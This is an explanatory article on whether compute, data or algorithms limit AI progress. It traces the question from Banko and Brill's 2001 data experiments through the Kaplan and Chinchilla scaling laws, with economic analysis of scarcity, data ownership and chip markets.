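# Compute versus data as bottlenecks in AI progress and their economic implications

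## What it means for compute, data or algorithms to limit AI progress

Building an artificial intelligence system takes compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the arithmetic used to train, test and run the system, and by extension the chips that perform it. Data is the material the system learns from, such as text, images or recorded attempts at a task. Algorithms are the methods that use compute and data to produce a capable system, including the model's design and training procedure. Since about 2001, researchers have disagreed over which of these inputs limits progress. The answer matters outside computer science because whoever controls a scarce input can charge for it or refuse to sell it.

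### How a language model learns

Most of the recent argument concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, usually billions of them, called parameters. Training means finding parameter values that make the output useful. The model takes in text as tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of 16.2 billion words that came to 22.9 billion tokens.

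Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Loss measures the error in these predictions as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text. If that probability was 0.5, the loss on the token is 0.69; if it was 0.01, the loss is 4.6.

In pre-training, a computer processes a huge body of text in batches, adjusting every parameter slightly after each batch to lower the loss. The resulting model predicts text well but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and skill. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task such as fixing a software bug, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. RL makes the distinction between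 compute and data less clear because developers use compute to generate the attempts, which serve as training data. People still have to supply many of the tasks and the means of scoring them.

### Counting compute

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them roughly one addition or multiplication. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, a common estimate of the compute C for one training run is

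C ≈ 6ND

When a model processes a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter. Training also requires a backward pass through the model. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth observation data, gives four operations per parameter for this pass, two to carry the error signal back to the previous layer and two to work out how the parameter should change. Training therefore takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, or about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for a model of 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens. Running the finished model needs only the forward pass, or about two FLOP per parameter for each token.

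The 6ND estimate leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this because their texts were short, about 1,000 tokens. By their formula, a model whose layers are 12,288 numbers wide needs less than 1 percent more compute than 6ND gives at that length, but about two thirds more at 100,000 tokens, so 6ND can be much too low for training on long documents. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should count only those in use.

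Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes the most widely used estimates of growth in AI inputs. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. The largest training run Epoch AI had on record in mid-2026, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Chip performance per dollar has grown much more slowly, by a factor of about 1.49 a year since 2023. Epoch AI found almost no improvement until mid-2024, then roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

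Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives growth of about 3.4 times a year. The result is rough because the two trends cover different periods, but it is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs rise 3.5 times a year. Most of the growth in training compute has therefore come from spending more money on more chips and longer runs.

Those figures describe final training runs, which produce the released models. Developers use far more compute for research, which includes small trial runs, tests of new ideas, generating synthetic data (training data that a model or program produces), and training models that are never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. Its estimates are 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai,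 two much smaller Chinese companies that had published accounts before listing on the stock exchange. These are shares of spending. Final runs' share of the computation performed is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving users in 2025, with a larger share going to research in 2024. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The roughly $500 million that Denain and Wu attribute to final training runs is about 7% of that. The size of a final run can therefore be a poor measure of how much compute matters to a company. GPT-5's final run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*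 (2025) put OpenAI's research compute budget at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Better algorithms reduce these costs. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Researchers' usual measures of it also include gains from better data, so data and algorithms are less distinct than the three-way division suggests.

### When an input becomes the bottleneck

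The bottleneck, or binding constraint, in AI progress is the input whose increase would raise progress most per dollar, given the present amounts of the others. The other inputs also limit progress, but only in the loose sense that more of them would help. If progress is a function f(C, D, A) of compute, data and algorithms, with input prices p_C, p_D and p_A, the bottleneck is the input with the largest value among (∂f/∂C)/p_C, (∂f/∂D)/p_D and (∂f/∂A)/p_A. This definition adapts an idea from development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) argued that the binding constraints on an economy differ from setting to setting, and that reformers with little political capital should find out which ones bind before they act.

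A hypothetical example shows how a bottleneck moves. Suppose a lab has 10 units of compute (C) and 20 units of data (D), each unit costs $1 million, and the lab's progress equals CD/(C + D). If compute then becomes ten times cheaper, the lab can buy 100 units with its old compute budget. The lower half of the table repeats the exercise for a lab whose progress equals C + D.

| How the inputs combine | Price of a unit of compute | Compute, data | Progress | Gain from $1 million more compute | Gain from $1 million more data |
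|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD/(C + D) | $1 million | 10, 20 | 6.7 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| CD/(C + D) | $0.1 million | 100, 20 | 16.7 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| C + D | $1 million | 10, 20 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| C + D | $0.1 million | 100, 20 | 120 | 10 | 1 |

At the lab with the CD/(C + D) formula, compute is the bottleneck at first, by about four to one. After the price of compute falls, data becomes the bottleneck, even though the lab's stock of data hasn't changed. However much compute this lab uses, its progress can't exceed 20, the size of that stock. At the other lab, the same fall in price makes data hardly worth buying.

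Economists call two inputs complements if their elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, and substitutes if it is above 1. σ is the percentage by which buyers shift the ratio of the inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. It is one half for the formula CD/(C + D) and infinite for C + D. The economists Jones and Tonetti use the phrase "weak links" for a σ below 1 between the tasks that make up an economy. In that case, the tasks that improve slowly hold back output, however fast the rest improve.

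AI inputs act partly as complements and partly as substitutes. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict loss from model size, data and compute, suggest that the inputs are complements. Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns whenever they enlarged the model or the dataset and held the other fixed. Ideas and compute are also complements in research, since it often takes a lot of compute to test whether an algorithm still works at large scale, as Ho (2026) points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Synthetic data makes compute and data substitutes to some extent, because it lets a developer replace some collected data with computation. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) describe both effects in *The Economics of AI Training Data* and note that nobody has measured the elasticities. Without an estimate of σ, we can't tell whether cheaper compute would make data the main bottleneck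 or mean that few developers need to buy it.

A lab that could freely buy every input would shift its spending until the last dollar spent on each input brought the same return, and it would then have no bottleneck. Bottlenecks last because something prevents the lab from shifting its spending this way. For example, chip factories take years to build, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that companies with budgets in the billions were waiting months or years for large chip orders.

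For the same reasons, a claim that some input is "the bottleneck" needs to specify a date, a task and a price. The date matters because the bottleneck shifts, even within the chip industry. In 2025, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited production, while the supply of processor dies did not, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The task matters because the same chips do not perform all work equally well. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The price matters because a price cut alone changed the bottleneck in the table.

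### Who gains when an input is scarce

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable, two properties that Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, put at the centre of growth theory. A good is rival if one party's use of it prevents another's, and excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. Rivalry depends only on technology, whereas excludability also depends on the law.

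Chips are both rival and excludable. A chip running one company's training job cannot run another's at the same time, and whoever holds the chip can deny everyone else access. Data is generally non-rival, because any number of companies can train on the same million images without using them up. Test questions are an exception, since they lose their value as a test once they leak into training data. A firm can exclude others from its data by encrypting it and keeping it in-house, but a published dataset is hard to withdraw.

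Ideas, like data, are non-rival, but they are harder to keep secret. Jones and Tonetti (2019) explain in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* that engineers take what they know with them when they change jobs, while a big dataset is easier to monitor. In their example of self-driving cars, the idea of machine learning was public, but each firm guarded its own driving data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* likewise rates excludability as high for compute, medium for data and low for algorithms.

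*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) states that weak links "are the source of scarcity and hence earn high returns". An input that becomes cheap and plentiful tends to earn less than its importance would suggest. Jones gives the example of computers, whose share of value added has stayed below 5 percent since 1985 even as they spread everywhere. But the supplier of a scarce input earns high returns only if it has few rivals and can exclude those who do not pay. If a thousand websites hold interchangeable text, each has to accept a low price, even if buyers badly need text.

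Both conditions hold for chips. In the early 2020s Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the usual AI chips, and TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced ones. Part of the gain is visible in prices. Google designs its own chips and pays roughly what they cost to make. At the end of 2025 its TPU v6e offered about two and a half times as much rated performance per dollar as the average AI chip sold, and Epoch AI attributes much of the difference to Nvidia's margins. A government with authority over such suppliers can also cut off a rival state's supply of chips, but it could hardly cut off access to a published algorithm.

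When data is scarce, developers pay whoever controls access to it, which is often not whoever created it. Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google for $60 million a year. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined 24 major data deals and found that only 7 paid the original creators. Most such licences are non-exclusive, so the seller can sell the same access to other developers, and the buyer gets no lasting lead over competitors who can afford it. A company that keeps its own data to itself is in a stronger position. Jones and Tonetti argue that fear of being displaced gives firms a reason to hoard data even where society would gain from its wide use.

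The inventor of a new algorithm can profit from it for as long as it stays secret, and researchers who take it to other firms can bargain for some of its value. Once it is public, every firm may use it, but those with larger training budgets save more. A method that halves the cost of training saves $50 million for a company planning a $100 million run and $5 billion for one planning a $10 billion run. If ideas spread quickly and chips do not, an algorithmic breakthrough can therefore be worth most to the firms that already own, or can afford to rent, the most compute.

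## 2001 to 2018: data as the scarce input

Around 2000, researchers working on language mostly tested their algorithms on collections of about a million words. Hundreds of billions of words were already online, but most methods needed labelled data, meaning examples that a person had marked with the correct answer, such as each word's part of speech. Because labelling was slow and expensive, researchers kept the data fixed and competed to find better algorithms. Experiments then suggested that more data would have helped more than better algorithms.

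### A billion words

*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) grew out of an effort to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft. Banko and Brill had to decide whether to work on new algorithms or train an old one on more text. They chose the task of picking the right word from a set that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". This task needs no hand labeling because well-edited text already contains the correct word, so a program can hide the word, guess it and check the guess. Banko and Brill could therefore collect a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem.

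They trained four standard algorithms on growing portions of the collection and tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Accuracy kept rising up to a billion words, by a roughly constant amount each time the data grew tenfold. *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper with a slightly different set of algorithms, reported that the worst algorithm trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on 1 million. A very simple program that memorised which word usually appeared between which neighbours was among the best at a million words but the worst at a billion, so comparisons on small collections may often have identified the wrong algorithm as best.

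More data could not fix every error. Banko and Brill examined a sample of the errors that one algorithm still made after training on a billion words, and they attributed 57 percent to sparse data, meaning that the sentence contained an informative word that had never appeared in training. Another 42 percent came from sentences whose nearby words were not enough to determine the answer, and fixing these required a better algorithm. Computers were also a limit, since one of the algorithms in the companion paper could not run on more than 100 million words.

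The larger difficulty was that few tasks come with correct answers already supplied. Banko and Brill estimated that checking the part of speech of every word in a billion-word collection would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million at $10 an hour. They also tried automatic labelling. They trained ten versions of a classifier on a million correctly labelled words, ran them over unlabelled text and added the cases on which all ten agreed to the training data. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2 percent to 97.2 percent with about 100 million unlabelled words, but fell to 95.9 percent with 500 million. Training on a billion correctly labelled words gave 98.8 percent. Banko and Brill thought the cases on which all ten agreed were probably unrepresentative, and that this bias eventually outweighed the benefit of more examples.

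Eight years later, three Google researchers turned the case for data into a general research strategy. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued that speech recognition and machine translation had advanced faster than tasks that look easier, such as sorting documents by topic, because people transcribe and translate every day for their own reasons. The European Union publishes its documents in many languages and broadcasters caption their programmes, which gives researchers a huge stock of worked examples without having to pay for them. People have no such everyday reason to parse sentences, so parsed examples don't accumulate in the same way. Halevy and colleagues advised researchers to use the data that already existed instead of hoping for annotations.

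*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* also argues that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models". The translation systems of the time consisted largely of memorised phrase tables, with general rules only where they worked better than memorising, as for dates and numbers. In another of the essay's examples, a program filled holes in photographs with patches from other photographs. The same algorithm did badly with thousands of pictures to draw on and quite well with millions. The essay argues from successes and contains no controlled comparison like Banko and Brill's, but it describes working practice at Google, which had an unusual amount of data. In 2006 Google had published counts of short word sequences from a trillion words of public web pages. The company wrote in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* that it wanted research groups to be able to take part whatever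 the size of their computers.

### ImageNet and 300 million images

Computer vision had no equivalent of well-edited text, because a photograph doesn't contain the name of what it shows. ImageNet filled the gap with images that people had sorted into categories. An annual contest used about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories, and in 2012 a neural network later called AlexNet won it. The correct category was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

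*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million parameters, trained for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. This type of network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image, dated from the 1980s. A large labelled dataset and cheap parallel computing had since become available at about the same time, so the 2012 result can't show which of the two had been holding the field back. A network that large would have memorised a small dataset instead of learning general patterns, and without the graphics cards the training would have taken too long to be practical. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected further gains from both faster chips and bigger datasets.

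Over the next five years, chips became more powerful and networks grew, but training datasets stayed about the same size. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) pointed out that researchers were still using the same million ImageNet images to train networks of 101 layers. To measure the effect of more data, the team used JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million images in 18,291 categories. An algorithm had assigned the labels, and about 20 percent of them were wrong. The team trained a network on these images, then trained it further on standard tasks.

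Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images. In symbols, with D for the number of images and a and b for constants that depend on the task and the network,

performance ≈ a + b log₁₀ D

so each tenfold increase in data adds the same b points. The gains were real but small. On ImageNet classification, starting from the 300 million images raised accuracy from 77.5 to 79.2 percent. That is 1.7 points for about 250 times as many images, or roughly 0.7 points for each tenfold increase if one ignores the poorer labels. On a test of finding objects in photographs, the score rose from 34.3 to 36.7 out of 100. The extra images seem to have mattered more than the extra categories: with 30 million images, a network trained on all 18,000 categories did only slightly better than one trained on about 1,000.

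Network size and training time also limited the results of this experiment. The object-finding gain was 3 points for a network of 152 layers but only 1.87 for one of 50 layers, so a lab with small networks would have concluded that more data hardly helped. Sun and colleagues suspected that small networks explained why performance had levelled off at 100 million images in an earlier study. Their own training run took two months on 50 graphics processors, and they ran out of time after covering the images four times instead of the planned ten. They considered their results an underestimate of what the data could do. A later review, *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), reported the same logarithmic pattern in Facebook's work with Instagram photographs and found that model size appeared to limit performance in every such study it covered.

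The case for data as the bottleneck was strongest in 2001, when Banko and Brill could add correctly labelled text at almost no cost and it improved every algorithm they tried. By 2017, another tenfold increase in images raised accuracy on ImageNet by less than a percentage point, and using the extra images properly required larger networks and months of computing.

### The data feedback loop

Sun and colleagues could run their experiment because they had access to Google's data. The labels in JFT-300M came from text on web pages, links between pages and user behaviour, and the collection grew out of the data behind Google's image search. When people search for "tortoise" and click on one picture rather than another, they are labelling images without being paid. A university could copy the paper's algorithm but had no search engine with which to collect these clicks.

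This is the basis of the data feedback loop, in which a product's users generate data, the company uses the data to improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. Economists and competition authorities worried that the loop would entrench whichever company was ahead. A newcomer would have few users and therefore little data, so its product would be worse and it would stay small.

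Under the logarithmic formula above, a company with ten times as much data as its rival stays b points ahead, however much both grow, as long as the ratio holds. To catch up, the smaller company must multiply its data by ten, which it can hardly do without taking most of the leader's customers. But customers may not notice a lead of a point or so. The leader's advantage is probably greater in rare cases. Halevy and colleagues stressed that much of the web consists of events that are individually rare but collectively frequent. A search engine with few users receives most unusual queries too seldom to learn from them.

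Direct evidence from inside a large company is scarce. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, used Amazon's records to study how the accuracy of its weekly demand forecasts depended on data. (Bajari was Amazon's chief economist, so the company had an interest in the answer.) They separated two dimensions: N, the number of products in a line of merchandise, and T, the number of periods for which Amazon had sold a product. Statistical theory suggested that forecast errors should shrink in proportion to

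1/√N + 1/√T

Both terms have diminishing returns, and the larger term dominates. For a line with 10,000 products and 100 weeks of sales history, the sum is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11. Quadrupling the number of products would reduce it to 0.105, while quadrupling the length of the history would reduce it to 0.06.

Amazon's forecasts improved as a product's sales history grew, but the gains shrank over time. With a few exceptions, adding products to a line made no visible difference. After controlling for both the length of the sales history and the number of products, the economists still found that forecasts improved over the years, which they attributed to better models and technology.

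These results count against the simplest version of the loop, in which a bigger company forecasts better because it has more data of every kind. A retailer that sells only toasters could forecast toaster sales about as well as Amazon once it had sold them for as long. Until then it would be at a disadvantage, but one that shrinks every week. The study is a limited test of the loop, however, because Amazon's product lines were already so large that the N term may have had little left to contribute. A very small shop might well gain from a wider range. The economists also measured only whether data improved forecasts, not whether better forecasts brought in customers, which the loop also requires.

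### Who should own the data

If the loop works even weakly, it matters who may use the data it produces. Jones and Tonetti built a growth model around this question, and a stripped-down version of it shows the main results. Suppose company i produces output Y_i with L_i workers and an amount of data D_i:

Y_i = D_i^η L_i

The exponent η measures how much data matters. If η is 0.1, doubling the data raises output by about 7 percent. Data is a by-product of sales, so let each unit sold yield one unit of data. A company that uses only its own data then has D_i = Y_i, and solving for output gives

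Y_i = L_i^(1/(1−η))

When η is 0.1, the exponent is 1.11, so a company that doubles its workforce produces 2.16 times as much. The feedback loop amplifies the advantage of size, but each round adds only a tenth as much as the one before, so the effect soon fades. A runaway lead would require η to be close to 1.

Now suppose there are N such companies and each can use the data of all. Because data is non-rival, each company has D_i = N·Y_i, and its output becomes

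Y_i = N^(η/(1−η)) · L_i^(1/(1−η))

With 100 companies and η at 0.1, sharing raises everyone's output by a factor of 1.67 with no extra workers. A merger of all 100 into one giant would raise total output by exactly the same factor, because the giant would also pool the data. A monopolist could therefore defend itself by pointing to the benefits of scale, but sharing provides those benefits without the monopoly. (Jones and Tonetti's full model gives a company's own data a different weight from other companies' data, and adds privacy, the founding of new companies and competition between varieties of a product.)

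Companies that own the data won't share this much of it, because they sell more only while the price covers the added risk of being displaced. If a sale brings in $10 million but raises the chance of losing a $1 billion business by 2 percentage points, the expected loss is $20 million and the company refuses. Most of that isn't a loss to society, because a competitor takes over the customers and serves them at least as well. The same companies use too much of their customers' data internally, because the customers bear the loss of privacy.

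If consumers own the data, they can sell the same records to many buyers, and they don't care which company survives. They do care about privacy, so they will hold some data back. Jones and Tonetti found that consumer ownership came close to the best possible outcome. In their model, a law against sharing protects privacy but can leave people worse off than company ownership does, because each company can then learn only from its own customers.

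*Is data nonrivalrous*, a commentary from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, objected that the result depends on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry. A record can be non-rival in use even though its value to the holder depends on competitors not having it, as with knowledge of which customers are about to leave. The model also covers only data that improves a product. Jones and Tonetti state in their slides for a 2020 conference that they left out price discrimination and data that helps a company make better-informed decisions. Amazon's demand forecasts are among the uses they left out, so Bajari's results can't be used to estimate η. Consumer ownership would also be hard to implement, because someone would have to set up a market where millions of people sell records that are each worth little.

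### The forecast of a Chinese data advantage

Kai-Fu Lee drew the best-known geopolitical conclusion from all this. Lee, a former head of Google China, ran Sinovation Ventures, a Beijing investment firm with a stake in the success of Chinese AI. At a forum in September 2018, he said that if data was the oil of the AI era, China would be its Saudi Arabia (Gao and Wu, 2018, *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil*). In his book *AI Superpowers*, published the same month, he predicted that China would overtake the United States in AI within a decade (Pressman and Chandler, 2018, *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*). In a talk at New York University, he said this might take as little as two years for business applications.

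Lee granted that American researchers were ahead but argued that this no longer mattered much. The main ideas of deep learning were public, and what remained was to apply them to one field after another, such as lending, advertising or speech recognition. *China's oceans of everyday data* (2020) summarises Lee's requirements for doing this as a suitable field, engineers to adapt the algorithms, powerful computers and a lot of labelled data. Lee argued that once a country had enough computers and competent engineers, the amount of data would decide who won. China had more internet users than any other country, and they did more of their daily business by phone. Tencent and Alibaba together held over a hundred times as much payment data as PayPal, Lee told the China-Britain Business Council, and companies could collect such data more easily in China than in the West.

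Lee's ten-year forecast runs until 2028, but several of the assumptions behind it failed when developers began to train large language models on the open web. The first was that useful data has to come with labels. Pre-training needs no labels, because the text itself contains the correct answer, as it did for Banko and Brill's "then" and "than". Developers no longer needed hundreds of millions of customers to label data for them before training a capable general model.

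Lee had also assumed that the valuable data would stay with the companies that served the users. But OpenAI trained GPT-3, the 2020 model that drew much of the field towards language, mostly on filtered web pages, plus books and Wikipedia. A company anywhere could copy public web pages with a small staff and a fast internet connection, and Tencent's payment records could not replace them.

A country's population turned out to be a poor predictor of its supply of training text. English dominates the open web, while much of what Chinese users write is inside apps that outside programs can't search. Chinese developers now complain of a shortage of good text in their own language. Lee's argument may still hold for lending or advertising, where a company learns from its own customers' records, though the Amazon study suggests that the returns from more data diminish even there.

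The forecast relied mainly on the assumption that computing power matters only up to a threshold, after which the outcome depends on data. Sun and colleagues had already found signs to the contrary in 2017. Their 300 million images helped the largest networks most, and two months of computing was too little to exploit them fully.

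## 2018 to 2022: scaling laws turn attention to compute

By 2017 researchers knew that large datasets called for large networks, but nobody had yet measured how much of each to use. Over the next five years they found formulas for choosing both in language models. The early formulas favoured using extra compute mostly to train bigger models, which made text seem plentiful. In 2022 researchers corrected the formulas, finding that the amount of text had to grow as fast as the model.

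### Compute as the input that researchers could count

According to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the compute behind the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace for chips, would have given a sevenfold increase.

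OpenAI named algorithms, data and compute as the drivers of progress, and tracked compute because the others are hard to measure. It looked only at well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time, so the trend can't show how much of the progress came from compute. OpenAI also listed important results that needed very little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind almost all later language models. That paper used about a 20,000th of AlphaGo Zero's compute.

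Most of the growth came from researchers paying to run more chips at once. OpenAI thought this could go on for several more years, since the hardware for the largest runs still cost less than $10 million. But the growth stalled almost immediately. A forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling in the compute used for the largest runs between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is a doubling roughly every five months.

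In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) drew a more general conclusion from 70 years of AI research: "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Chess researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton conceded that building in human knowledge always helps at first, but argued that over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, computation becomes much cheaper and methods that can use more of it do better.

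Sutton argued against relying on hand-built knowledge, as Halevy and colleagues had ten years earlier. He credited the success of speech recognition partly to huge training sets, and the two methods he recommended, search and learning, are families of algorithms, so he wasn't claiming that data or algorithms are unimportant. He didn't estimate how much compute a given improvement takes or promise that enlarging any particular system would work. He also chose his examples in hindsight, so they can't show how often relying on computation fails.

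Sutton's explanation rests on the falling cost of computation, while OpenAI attributed most of the recent growth in computation to larger purchases. Falling costs let everyone use a successful method a few years later, but competitors need the same budget to match a result that came from one company buying ten times as many chips.

### The first scaling laws

To decide whether a larger purchase is worthwhile, a company needs to know what it will get for the money. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, had taken a first step at the Chinese company Baidu. They cut training sets for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition into portions, each about twice the size of the last, and looked for the best model size for each portion. The work took about 50 years of processor time. In every field the error followed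 a power law in the number of training examples m:

error = k · m^(−b)

Theory had suggested that b should be 0.5 or 1, but measured values ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. For translation from German to English, b was about 0.128, so halving the error takes 2^(1/0.128), or about 225, times as much data. Better algorithms lowered k and left b unchanged. With b at 0.128, an algorithm that cuts the error by a tenth has the same effect as using about 2.3 times as much data. Hestness and colleagues thought Banko and Brill's 2001 results also looked like a power law. When b is small, a power law is hard to tell apart from the logarithmic pattern of the earlier studies over a limited range of data sizes.

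Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, extended this to model size and compute. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When only one input was limiting, the loss L followed

L = (N_c/N)^0.076 for parameters

L = (D_c/D)^0.095 for tokens

L = (C_c/C)^0.050 for compute, if divided optimally

where N_c, D_c and C_c are constants that depend on how one splits text into tokens. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 percent, doubling the tokens by 6 percent and doubling the compute by 3 percent. Compared with these effects, the shape of the network hardly mattered. Networks with the same number of parameters differed in loss by only a few percent, whether they were deep and narrow or shallow and wide.

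Large models also learned more from each token. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data" and concluded that a developer with a fixed compute budget should train a very large model and stop long before it has finished improving. In their fits, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text.

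Kaplan and colleagues also pointed out that their formulas had to fail eventually. If the amount of text grows this slowly, the compute formula at some point predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows. They estimated that this would happen at around 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten.

Within months, OpenAI came within a factor of three of that figure. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, using about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Following the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, the team trained GPT-3 on far fewer tokens than was usual for a model of that size. The team had 410 billion tokens of filtered web text and used less than half of them, so the supply of text didn't limit GPT-3's training.

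The loss followed the compute trend for another two orders of magnitude, with at most a slight departure. The lower loss brought useful skills. With a few worked examples in its input and no further training, GPT-3 correctly supplied the missing last word of a passage 86 percent of the time, against 68 percent for the best earlier system. Compared with a system that could look up documents, GPT-3 scored higher on one test of factual questions and lower on two others, though it had to answer from memory.

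GPT-3 was a good test of whether more compute would lower the loss as predicted. It couldn't show whether OpenAI had split that compute well between model size and data, because the company trained all eight sizes of the model on the same 300 billion tokens. Other developers copied this approach, training larger models on about 300 billion tokens. AI21's Jurassic-1 had 178 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing had 530 billion. If this approach was right, a newcomer to language modelling needed a great many chips but only a fraction of the web's text.

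### How to divide a compute budget

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind reopened the question of how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they set nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each, using less text for the larger models. For each budget, loss plotted against model size formed a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point marked the best size.

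They also fitted a formula to all their results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. Several words can reasonably follow "she ordered a", and no model can always predict which one the writer chose. A/N^α is the additional loss from having only N parameters. B/D^β is the additional loss from training on only D tokens. If D is fixed, making the model larger cannot bring its loss below E + B/D^β.

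*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) offers one theoretical explanation for the data term. It assumes that text consists of independent patterns, that the k-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to k^(−s), with s above 1, and that models learn common patterns first. A model trained on D tokens can then learn patterns down to a rank proportional to D^(1/s), and the rarer patterns contribute a loss proportional to D^(−(s−1)/s). Returns diminish because most new text repeats patterns the model has already learned.

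To find the best division of a budget, one minimises L under the constraint C = 6ND. Replacing D by C/(6N) leaves a function of N alone, and setting its derivative to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, 1 percent more parameters would lower the loss by exactly as much as 1 percent more tokens. Both cost the same extra compute, so neither is the bottleneck, provided that text is free. Solving for N and D gives

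N = G · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) · (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both N and D grow with the square root of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for N in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, far below the 0.73 of Kaplan and colleagues. At the scale of the largest models of the time, the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

With D = 20N, the constraint becomes C = 120N². A budget of 10^26 FLOP then corresponds to about 0.9 trillion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, 60 times as much text as GPT-3 was trained on. With 100 times as much compute, 10^28 FLOP, both rise tenfold, to about 9 trillion parameters and 180 trillion tokens. Under the exponents of Kaplan and colleagues, the same increase in compute would have required only 3.5 times as much text. If compute grows fivefold a year, the 20-to-1 rule implies that demand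 for text grows about 2.2 times a year. This prospect led researchers to ask how much text exists.

The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the DeepMind paper's charts and fitted the formula again. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter at the scale DeepMind had tested, which contradicted the paper's other two methods. For a model with a trillion parameters it called for 94 trillion tokens, against 21 trillion from one of those methods. Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit gave about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the rest of the paper:

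L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

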